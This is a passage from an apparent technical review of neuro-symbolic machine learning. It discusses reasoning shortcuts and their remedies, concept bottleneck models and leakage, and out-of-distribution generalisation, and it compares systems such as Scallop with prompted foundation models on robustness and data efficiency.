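A second task would also help in the driving example. If the network trains on the ambulance's decisions as well as the car's, it has to distinguish a red light alone from any scene with a pedestrian. This reduces the 27 possible readings to four. The network could still be wrong about whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light, but neither vehicle's decision depends on that. However, someone has to collect labels for the second task, and there is no general method for choosing a good second task.

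Concept labels are the most reliable remedy, but they may have to cover combinations of concepts as well as single ones. A flexible network trained with labels for pictures that show only a pedestrian or only a red light may still misidentify the concepts in a picture that shows both. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

### Changing the training objective

Some remedies need no concept labels. One is to make the network reconstruct each image from its concepts, which stops different digits from sharing a symbol. This rules out two of the six readings left in the addition task, one that treats the 3 and the 5 as the same digit and another that treats the 2 and the 4 as the same digit.

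Reconstruction requires a second network and is much harder for a street scene than for a single digit. Contrastive learning is a less demanding way to discourage shared symbols. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, but it does not guarantee that symbols won't be shared.

An entropy term penalises the network for overusing some symbols. It averages the predicted probabilities over many images and is lowest when every symbol is equally common. A network that reads every image as 0 gets the highest penalty. The term can't detect when the network swaps two digits, and it pushes the network to predict rare concepts too often.

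Marconato and colleagues tried these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, with networks that already read each digit separately. The table shows concept scores out of 100:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
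| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, and the best combination depended on the system. Takemura and colleagues' count helps explain why reconstruction failed. Even if every digit has its own symbol, one shortcut remains, in which the network reads all even digits as odd and all odd digits as even. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the semantic loss did worse in the last two rows because their version has an extra neural layer.

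Some remedies also made the sums less accurate. The entropy term improved the concepts in Logic Tensor Networks but lowered the score for sums from 98.1 to 81.9.

On the BDD-OIA driving data, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5. The entropy term alone raised it to 48.1 and slightly improved the choice of actions. Using both raised the concept score to 61.7.

### Separate objects, prototypes and borrowed labels

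Processing each object separately prevented shortcuts in the three-bit task and in complete MNIST addition, but not in MNIST-EvenOdd. Street scenes also need a detector to find the objects first, which adds errors.

Prototypes need only a few labels for each concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia introduced a method in 2025 in which a network turns each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get its prototype. The method gives a concept a higher probability when a new image is closer to its prototype. For example, if an image is at distance 1 from the "red light" prototype and distance 3 from the "pedestrian" prototype, a softmax over the negative distances gives "red light" a probability of 0.88.

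If the images of each concept form a distinct cluster, one labelled example per concept, called a prototype, can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every example. Marconato and colleagues report that both methods prevented all shortcuts on variants of MNIST addition and on two collections of artificial pictures. Neither method prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, where the concepts are harder to separate visually.

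A pretrained vision-language model can also supply the labels. This costs far less than human labelling, and such a model can probably already distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic light. But Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which these models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, and a network trained on the models' labels can learn the same mistakes. It is still unclear how much these labels reduce shortcuts.

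Some researchers instead rename the symbols after training to match what the network learned. This works if the network has only swapped symbols, for example by using "8" for every 4 and "4" for every 8. If it uses "6" for both 0 and 8, renaming cannot separate the two digits.

### Making a network unsure about ambiguous concepts

If some shortcuts remain, a network can at least avoid being confident about the affected concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) do this by training several networks one after another and averaging their predictions. Each network is trained to get the labels right while predicting concepts that differ from those the earlier networks predicted.

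Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Each is fully confident, but their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The car still stops, because both labels lead to stopping. If the networks agree about green lights, their average stays confident there. The combined system is therefore uncertain only where the rules and data allow more than one labelling.

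Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A network that is 95% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.55. The table shows the error for concepts in DeepProbLog:

| Method | MNIST-Half: familiar pairs of digits | MNIST-Half: new pairs | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
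| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

BEARS averages several networks, as an ordinary ensemble does, but it also specifically pushes them towards different concepts, which seems to be why it worked. Five to ten networks were enough, though training time grows with each one. The remaining error is large, especially on real driving scenes.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues consider this correct because, they say, the training data determine only the 0. But as Takemura and colleagues describe the task, the examples 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 also determine the 1. If the training data were the same, the uncertainty about the 1 was unnecessary.

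People can also use the uncertainty to choose which labels to add. In a test with Kandinsky pictures, DeepProbLog started with ten labelled red squares, and the researchers then labelled the objects it was least sure about. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 more labels, whereas without it accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than when they chose objects at random.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, achieve something similar with one network. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in stages, so that each prediction can depend on the concepts already revealed. Suppose that two images show a 0 and a 1, and the label says only that the digits differ. The network might first reveal the left digit, as 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it chose 0, it then predicts 1 for the right digit, and the other way round.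 The readings "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" therefore each have a probability of 0.5, and both fit the label.

A network that treats the two digits as independent can't represent this uncertainty. The diffusion model assumes independence only within each stage, so it can reuse existing methods for calculating probabilities. During training, it learns to restore hidden concepts and to predict the labels through the symbolic program. An extra term encourages it to cover every set of concepts that fits. Marconato and colleagues' overview reports that the diffusion model matches or outperforms BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy for unfamiliar data.

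Neither method can determine which reading is correct, so a user who sees "pedestrian 50%, red light 50%" still has to look at the road or ask for more labels.

### Correcting concepts while the system is in use

A concept bottleneck model learns from images labelled with concepts. One part predicts the concepts, and another part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person can therefore replace a wrong concept and let the model recalculate the answer. Marra and colleagues add that users have to understand the concepts and be able to act on them.

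Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues tested these models in 2020 on X-rays of knees and photographs of 200 bird species. For the knees, the model predicted features such as bone spurs and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. Correcting two of the predicted features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also substantially improved bird identification. Without them, the best bottleneck model identified about 80% of the birds, roughly two percentage points less than an ordinary network.

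These gains show what perfect corrections can achieve, because the researchers took them from the dataset's labels instead of asking people to examine new images. The bird results also overstate the benefit, because every bird of a species had the same feature labels, even if a feature wasn't visible in a particular photograph, so each correction revealed information about the species.

Human ratings of a system's behaviour are less useful for correcting concepts. Developers often train language models on such ratings, but Marra and colleagues note that this feedback doesn't ensure that a model's internal symbols have the intended meanings. People would approve of the car stopping for a pedestrian even if it had classified the pedestrian as a red light.

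### When concept scores carry hidden information

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with a model that had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to classify other digits as odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of those digits, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it did considerably better.

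This happened because the scores weren't exactly zero. If a 7 typically gets 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 6 gets 0.05, the next part of the model can learn to tell 7s from 6s, even though a person would read both scores as "no".

Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. If a score of 0.8 for "bone spur" also carries information about the rest of the knee, changing it to 1 removes that information, and the predicted grade could become less accurate. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the hidden information but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. If the second part is trained on the correct concepts instead, it never learns to use the hidden information. A hand-written rule for combining the concepts has the same advantage.

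Designers may accept a less strict bottleneck because it can score higher. In Marconato and colleagues' tests on driving data, one model predicted some unnamed concepts as well as the 21 labelled ones. It scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts, both higher than DeepProbLog trained with concept labels. But a person can't check or correct the unnamed concepts, and the model doesn't guarantee that its actions follow the safety rules.

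Correct concepts don't guarantee correct predictions if the model also has to learn how to combine them. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. Suppose the model represents even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learns to subtract the second value from the first. It gets the right answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gets −1 instead of 1. Correcting the concepts wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the learned rule.

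### Correcting the rule a model has learned

People can also correct which concepts a model uses. Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial pictures with misleading training data. For example, one class of pictures always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures.

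Their system first describes each object's shape, size, colour and material, and classifies the picture from those descriptions. Its explanations showed that it was relying on "grey". A user can instruct it never to use colour for this class, and further training penalises the model whenever colour influences its decision. This raised accuracy on the test pictures from about 82% to 91%. An ordinary image network scored about 70%, and correcting it through maps of important pixels hardly helped. Such a map can highlight the cube, but it can't show whether the network is using the cube's shape or its colour.

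The corrections in the main experiments came from the dataset's known rules, not from users who had to discover the problem. These experiments therefore show that the model can use a correct instruction, but not how often people would give one.

Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that play the video game *Pong*. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary neural agents did this, and their performance collapsed when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the researchers built agents that choose their moves using named concepts, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. These agents also relied on the opponent, but the researchers could see this by reading their decision rules.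 The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of concepts and retrained the agent, which played well without seeing the opponent.

This is good evidence that people can find and repair a bad strategy when its concepts are reliable. A separate tool identified the objects in the game, so "ball" referred to the ball. If the agent had learned "ball" only from its scores, the symbol might have tracked the opponent's paddle, and the agent's rules would still have looked sensible to a reader.

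## Generalisation, robustness and the need for data

The neural *Pong* agents played well until the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. Inputs with the paddle hidden are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. Advocates of neuro-symbolic learning expect explicit rules to make such failures rarer and to reduce the training data a network needs.

Adding five handwritten digits shows why this is plausible. A network that predicts the sum directly has to learn 46 classes, some of them very rare. If the digits are random, 6% of examples add up to 22, but only one in 100,000 adds up to 0. Using each of the 60,000 MNIST training images once gives 12,000 examples, so probably none would add up to 0. A system that already has the rule of addition only needs to learn to recognise the ten digits, each of which appears in thousands of images. It can then work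 out a sum that never came up in training.

Marra and colleagues present both benefits as hypotheses, and say researchers should test how much these benefits depend on the rules holding in the new setting. For example, the rules of addition hold for numbers of any length, but a rule that cars keep to the left doesn't hold in France. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) that there are no general guarantees for out-of-distribution inputs. They consider rule-based methods very good at combining known parts, but only in limited scenarios.

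### Problems larger than those in training

A system can generalise to larger problems even if nobody writes its rules. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that represents each relation, such as which blocks stand on which, as a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of objects. The same small network computes every entry of the next table, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects. To work out whether something is standing on a block, the network takes the largest of the relevant entries. Further layers combine such results into longer deductions.

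Dong and colleagues trained the network on small problems and tested it on larger ones. They compared it with a memory network, an ordinary neural model that looks up stored facts:

| Task | Size in training | Size in test | Memory network | Neural Logic Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person have a father? | 20 people | 100 people | 59.8% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | Up to 12 blocks | 50 blocks | 0% | 100% |
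| Sorting numbers | Up to 12 numbers | 50 numbers | 90% | 100% |
| Finding a path | Up to 12 points | 50 points | 12% | 100% |

On families of 20, the memory network answered the first question correctly 99.9% of the time. The sorting task is easier than it looks, since the system receives every comparison between two numbers and can keep swapping pairs that are in the wrong order. The path test used larger maps, but the routes were not longer. The network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of deduction it can perform.

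The Neural Logic Machine needs symbols as input, so these tests don't involve reading images. Its learned rules are hidden in its weights, and Dong and colleagues leave extracting them to future work. A system can therefore generalise perfectly on these tasks without having readable rules. ∂ILP, which produces readable rules, also scored 100% on the family questions but couldn't do the blocks tasks.

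Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, started from images and had their system, NToC, learn the rules as well. The symbolic part begins with a formula that allows everything. It repeatedly splits the formula into cases and removes those that the network's predictions don't support, and the network then trains on the remaining rules. Liu and colleagues trained several systems to add three-digit numbers and tested them on longer ones. DeepProbLog received the correct rules, and the LSTM and the Differentiable Neural Computer are ordinary neural networks:

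| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 20 digits, familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the rules | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 60.7% |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 73.3% |
| NToC | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 91.9% |

The last column uses images from the training set. NToC does far better there, so most of its errors on new images come from misread digits.

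The neural networks get far fewer long sums right largely because a 20-digit sum has many more columns where an error can occur. If errors in different columns are independent, NToC gets about 98% of columns right at both 5 and 20 digits, the Differentiable Neural Computer gets about 97% right at both lengths, and the LSTM falls only from 96% to 95%. All three therefore learned a procedure that carries over to longer numbers, but NToC makes fewer mistakes per column. Receiving the digits one column at a time, starting with the ones, helped all three.

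Liu and colleagues also used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They trained the systems on five disks and tested them on seven or nine. NToC predicted 86.1% of the test sequences correctly, compared with 79.3% for the LSTM and 66.7% for the Differentiable Neural Computer. DeepProbLog, which again had the correct rules, scored 89.0%.

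In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had robots attempt the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using either a neuro-symbolic system or vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 95% of the time on the standard puzzle, compared with 34% for the purely neural models. On a harder version that was not in the training data, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Training the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for the neural models, and used about 1% of the energy. The Tower of Hanoi suits symbolic methods unusually well because its rules are exact and a short program can solve it.

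A similar division of labour worked in simulated household tasks, which are less structured. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model extracts a few relevant facts from images, and a symbolic search plans the actions. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated home and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. Models that acted directly on the images, including much larger ones, did substantially worse.

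### New combinations of familiar symbols

Reading the symbols correctly doesn't guarantee that a system can use them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks. The standard version goes from the picture to the solution in one step. The new version improves its solution over several steps, checking it against the rules each time. Both recognised about 95% of the training digits, but they differed greatly on unfamiliar puzzles:

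| What was new in the test | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Puzzles that need longer chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

Neither version could label the new digits correctly in the first test. The several-step version could still solve most of the puzzles because its internal representations of different digits, such as 7 and 8, were far enough apart for it to treat them as different symbols. A user reading its digit labels would have found almost all of them wrong.

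Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. This is convincing for systems that reason with fuzzy logic inside a network, but it doesn't apply to systems that pass their symbols to an exact solver. If the digits were right, the solver would use the same method to solve a hard Sudoku as an easy one. A version that received the correct symbols in advance reasoned worse than the version that had to read them. This is hard to explain, but Shahid and Rothe suggest that noisy input made the reasoning more robust.

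### Scallop and ordinary networks compared

The studies so far mostly measured accuracy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, by Luke Richards and colleagues, also examines how well systems withstand interference. It compares Scallop with ordinary networks that read the input in the same way but then use more neural layers where Scallop uses a logic program.

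Richards and colleagues tested two kinds of interference. In an adversarial attack, someone uses the system's own gradients to calculate a tiny change to the input that causes a mistake. Corruptions, such as fog, blur or rotation, don't target a particular system. The measure is the same for both:

share of accuracy lost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under interference) / normal accuracy

The table shows the most accurate Scallop setting for each task:

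| Task | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: Scallop | Lost to attack: network | Lost to attack: Scallop | Lost to corruption: network | Lost to corruption: Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18% | 7% | 48% | 35% |
| Adding five digits | 28.3% | 96.8% | 99% | 11% | 58% | 48% |
| Counting the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 31% | 7% | 28% | 13% |
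| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 71.5% | 97% | 97% | 20% | 19% |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% | 60% | 79% | 30% | 28% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71% | 99% | – | – |
| Recognising spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% | 66% | 85% | – | – |

The largest gap is on five-digit sums, where the ordinary network never really learned the task. Richards and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of some sums. Counting is a fairer test of robustness because both systems did it well. Under attack, the network lost 31% of its accuracy and Scallop lost only 7%, probably because an attacker can exploit flaws in how a network learned to count but can't change a written rule. The digit reader remains vulnerable in both systems.

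On the remaining tasks, the rules didn't improve robustness to attack. Scallop was less accurate on CIFAR-10, and attacks reduced its accuracy more on the leaf and spoken-word tasks. Both CIFAR-10 results are weak by current standards, since well-trained networks of the same type exceed 90% accuracy.

Scallop's confidence was also no more reliable than the network's. Where the two were nearly equal in accuracy, they were nearly equal in average calibration error, and on CIFAR-10 the error was 0.16 for Scallop and 0.13 for the network. On spoken words, the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers was smaller when Scallop used more proofs. The gap was 11.2 percentage points with three proofs and 2.6 with the 20 likeliest proofs, compared with 6.5 for the network.

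### The Pathfinder shortcut

The Pathfinder task is to decide whether a line connects two dots in a small picture. Scallop's network estimates whether each of the 1,024 pixels contains a dot and whether each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels belongs to a line. The program then looks for a connected route between two dots.

Scallop was about as accurate as the ordinary network, so its accuracy gave no sign that its predicted dots and lines were unrelated to those in the picture. Richards and colleagues found this when they plotted the predictions. The network predicted much the same pattern for every picture, and switched a single dot on or off to make the program answer "connected" or "not connected".

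This is a reasoning shortcut, and it may explain why attacks removed nearly all of Scallop's accuracy. An attacker only had to flip one dot. But the evidence for that link comes from one task. Scallop also lost more accuracy than the network on leaves and spoken words, where Richards and colleagues did not report a shortcut.

The example also shows a weakness in how the study assesses interpretability. Richards and colleagues rank a system as more interpretable if it has intermediate symbols and a trace, so Scallop ranks highest by design, without any measurement. By that standard, the Pathfinder system is more interpretable than the ordinary network even though its symbols are meaningless. The symbols were still useful, because plotting them revealed the problem, and an ordinary network with the same accuracy would have had nothing as easy to check.

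### Learning from less data

Richards and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with part of the training data:

| Task | Network, 5% of data | Scallop, 5% of data | Network, 25% of data | Scallop, 25% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 17.8% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| Counting 3s and 4s among three digits | 93.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.1% | 30.1% | 58.8% | 51.6% |
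| Recognising spoken words | 44.6% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 74.8% |

Rules greatly reduced the data needed for addition, slightly reduced it for counting, and did not reduce it for the other two tasks. Addition has many possible answers, some of them rare, and with the rule the network doesn't have to learn each one separately.

With 10% of the training data, the ordinary network still got only 27.9% of the three-digit sums right, so its accuracy jumped somewhere between 10% and 25% of the data. The network that failed on five digits may have had too little data to reach a similar threshold. More training data might therefore have closed much of the gap between 28% and 97%.

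### Trained systems and prompted models

A foundation model needs no training data for the task beyond a few examples in its prompt. Stein and colleagues compared two trained systems, Scallop and ISED, with foundation models that supplied symbols to a program. One task used short handwritten formulas, and another used the family stories of CLUTRR:

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted system |
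|---|---|---|
| Adding five digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten formulas | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| CLUTRR | 40.0% | 79.0% |

Prompting won on CLEVR partly because the trained system was weak: the Concept Learner had done much better there in 2019.

The foundation models date from 2024 and early 2025, so some of these gaps are probably out of date. Within the study, accuracy on five-digit sums rose from 7.5% with the smallest Qwen model to 79.0% with the largest. GPT-4o scored 86.0%, which means it read about 97% of individual digits correctly, and a modest improvement in reading would let it match Scallop.

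Stein and colleagues argue that training makes a system fit the peculiarities of one dataset. They added 3% random noise to the images, too little to hinder a human reader. On handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, it fell by 11 and 6 points respectively. The trained systems were still more accurate on both tasks, but on five-digit sums the trained system became less accurate than the prompted one. Adding noisy images to the training data might prevent much of this loss.

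The program also helped the prompted models. When Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned in words, its accuracy on CLUTRR fell as the questions required more steps. When it only extracted the facts and a program combined them, accuracy stayed high. The CLEVR results were similar.

### When Scallop was right and Gemini was wrong

To find out where the trained system's advantage came from, Stein and colleagues looked at questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted Gemini system got wrong. They checked how often Scallop had also predicted the correct symbols:

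| Task | Share of these answers with correct symbols |
|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 0% |
| CLEVR | 14% |
| Leaves, judged by people | 16% |

In one CLUTRR story, Scallop produced the unsupported claim that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led the program to the right answer. In a CLEVR picture, it misclassified a large sphere as small, but the question didn't depend on that sphere.

These percentages don't apply to all of Scallop's correct answers. The selection favours questions on which correct symbols don't lead to the correct answer, because Gemini would otherwise have been more likely to get them right. The CLUTRR program, for example, lacked some needed rules, so in some stories only a false fact could produce the right answer. Stein and colleagues call all such cases "symbol hallucination", a broader category than reasoning shortcuts because it includes mistakes that make up for a faulty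 program.

The leaf dataset has no labels for edge, shape or texture, so ten people judged 15 of Scallop's predictions for each feature. All the predictions came from plants that Scallop had identified correctly and Gemini had not. The participants rejected 58.8% of the edge labels and 60.0% of the shape labels. Their agreement was only fair (0.32 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these figures are rough. They also rejected 46.7% of the texture labels, but that figure means almost nothing because the photographs don't reliably show texture.

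Gemini labelled the edge of one leaf smooth, while Scallop labelled it finely toothed, as the program required to name the right plant. Scallop may have learned to recognise the species and then reported whatever features the program associated with it. The comparison by Richards and colleagues fits this explanation, since a plain network identified the plants slightly better without named features. On this task, a readable explanation such as "finely toothed edge, smooth surface" could mostly describe the database entry.

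### What decides whether rules help

Addition is exact, so a correct reading of the digits always gives the right sum. An incomplete program, like the one for CLUTRR, may not derive the right answer from a correct reading, and may derive it from an incorrect one.

Writing exact rules is becoming easier. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tests language models that write the rules themselves. The quality of those rules can depend on the notation. The open model Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.99 when it reasoned first and then wrote constraints in CPMpy, a Python library. Its score fell to 0.72 when it had to use DIMACS, a bare numerical format for solvers.

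An exact rule still helps little if the picture doesn't show the concepts it uses. The CIFAR-10 program had a different set of properties for each class, but a cat differed from a dog only in having retractable claws, which few photographs show. The network can satisfy this rule most easily by treating "retractable claws" as another name for "cat". The rule then adds nothing to the class label and may hinder learning. The program also gave every aeroplane wheels, even those photographed in flight with their wheels folded away.

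The comparison also depends on how strong the neural network is. Some plain transformers generalise far beyond their training data. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), one was more than 90% accurate on sequences 53 times as long as those in training when the task let it find items by matching symbols, but it barely generalised on a similar task that required it to count positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) found a similar difference in models that write out their steps. On some tasks they generalised almost perfectly to much longer problems, while on others they did so only after training on their own answers to gradually longer problems.

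A larger network doesn't necessarily help. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, tested them on sizes 8 to 10, and found that the structure of the puzzle mattered more than the scale of the model. *REASON* (2026) reports that small neuro-symbolic systems matched or beat much larger language models on complex reasoning tasks. A fair test of a rule would therefore use a neural network that suits the task, with enough data and room to write out its steps. The five-digit sums didn't meet this standard, because the ordinary network had to go from five images to one of 46 answers without any intermediate steps.
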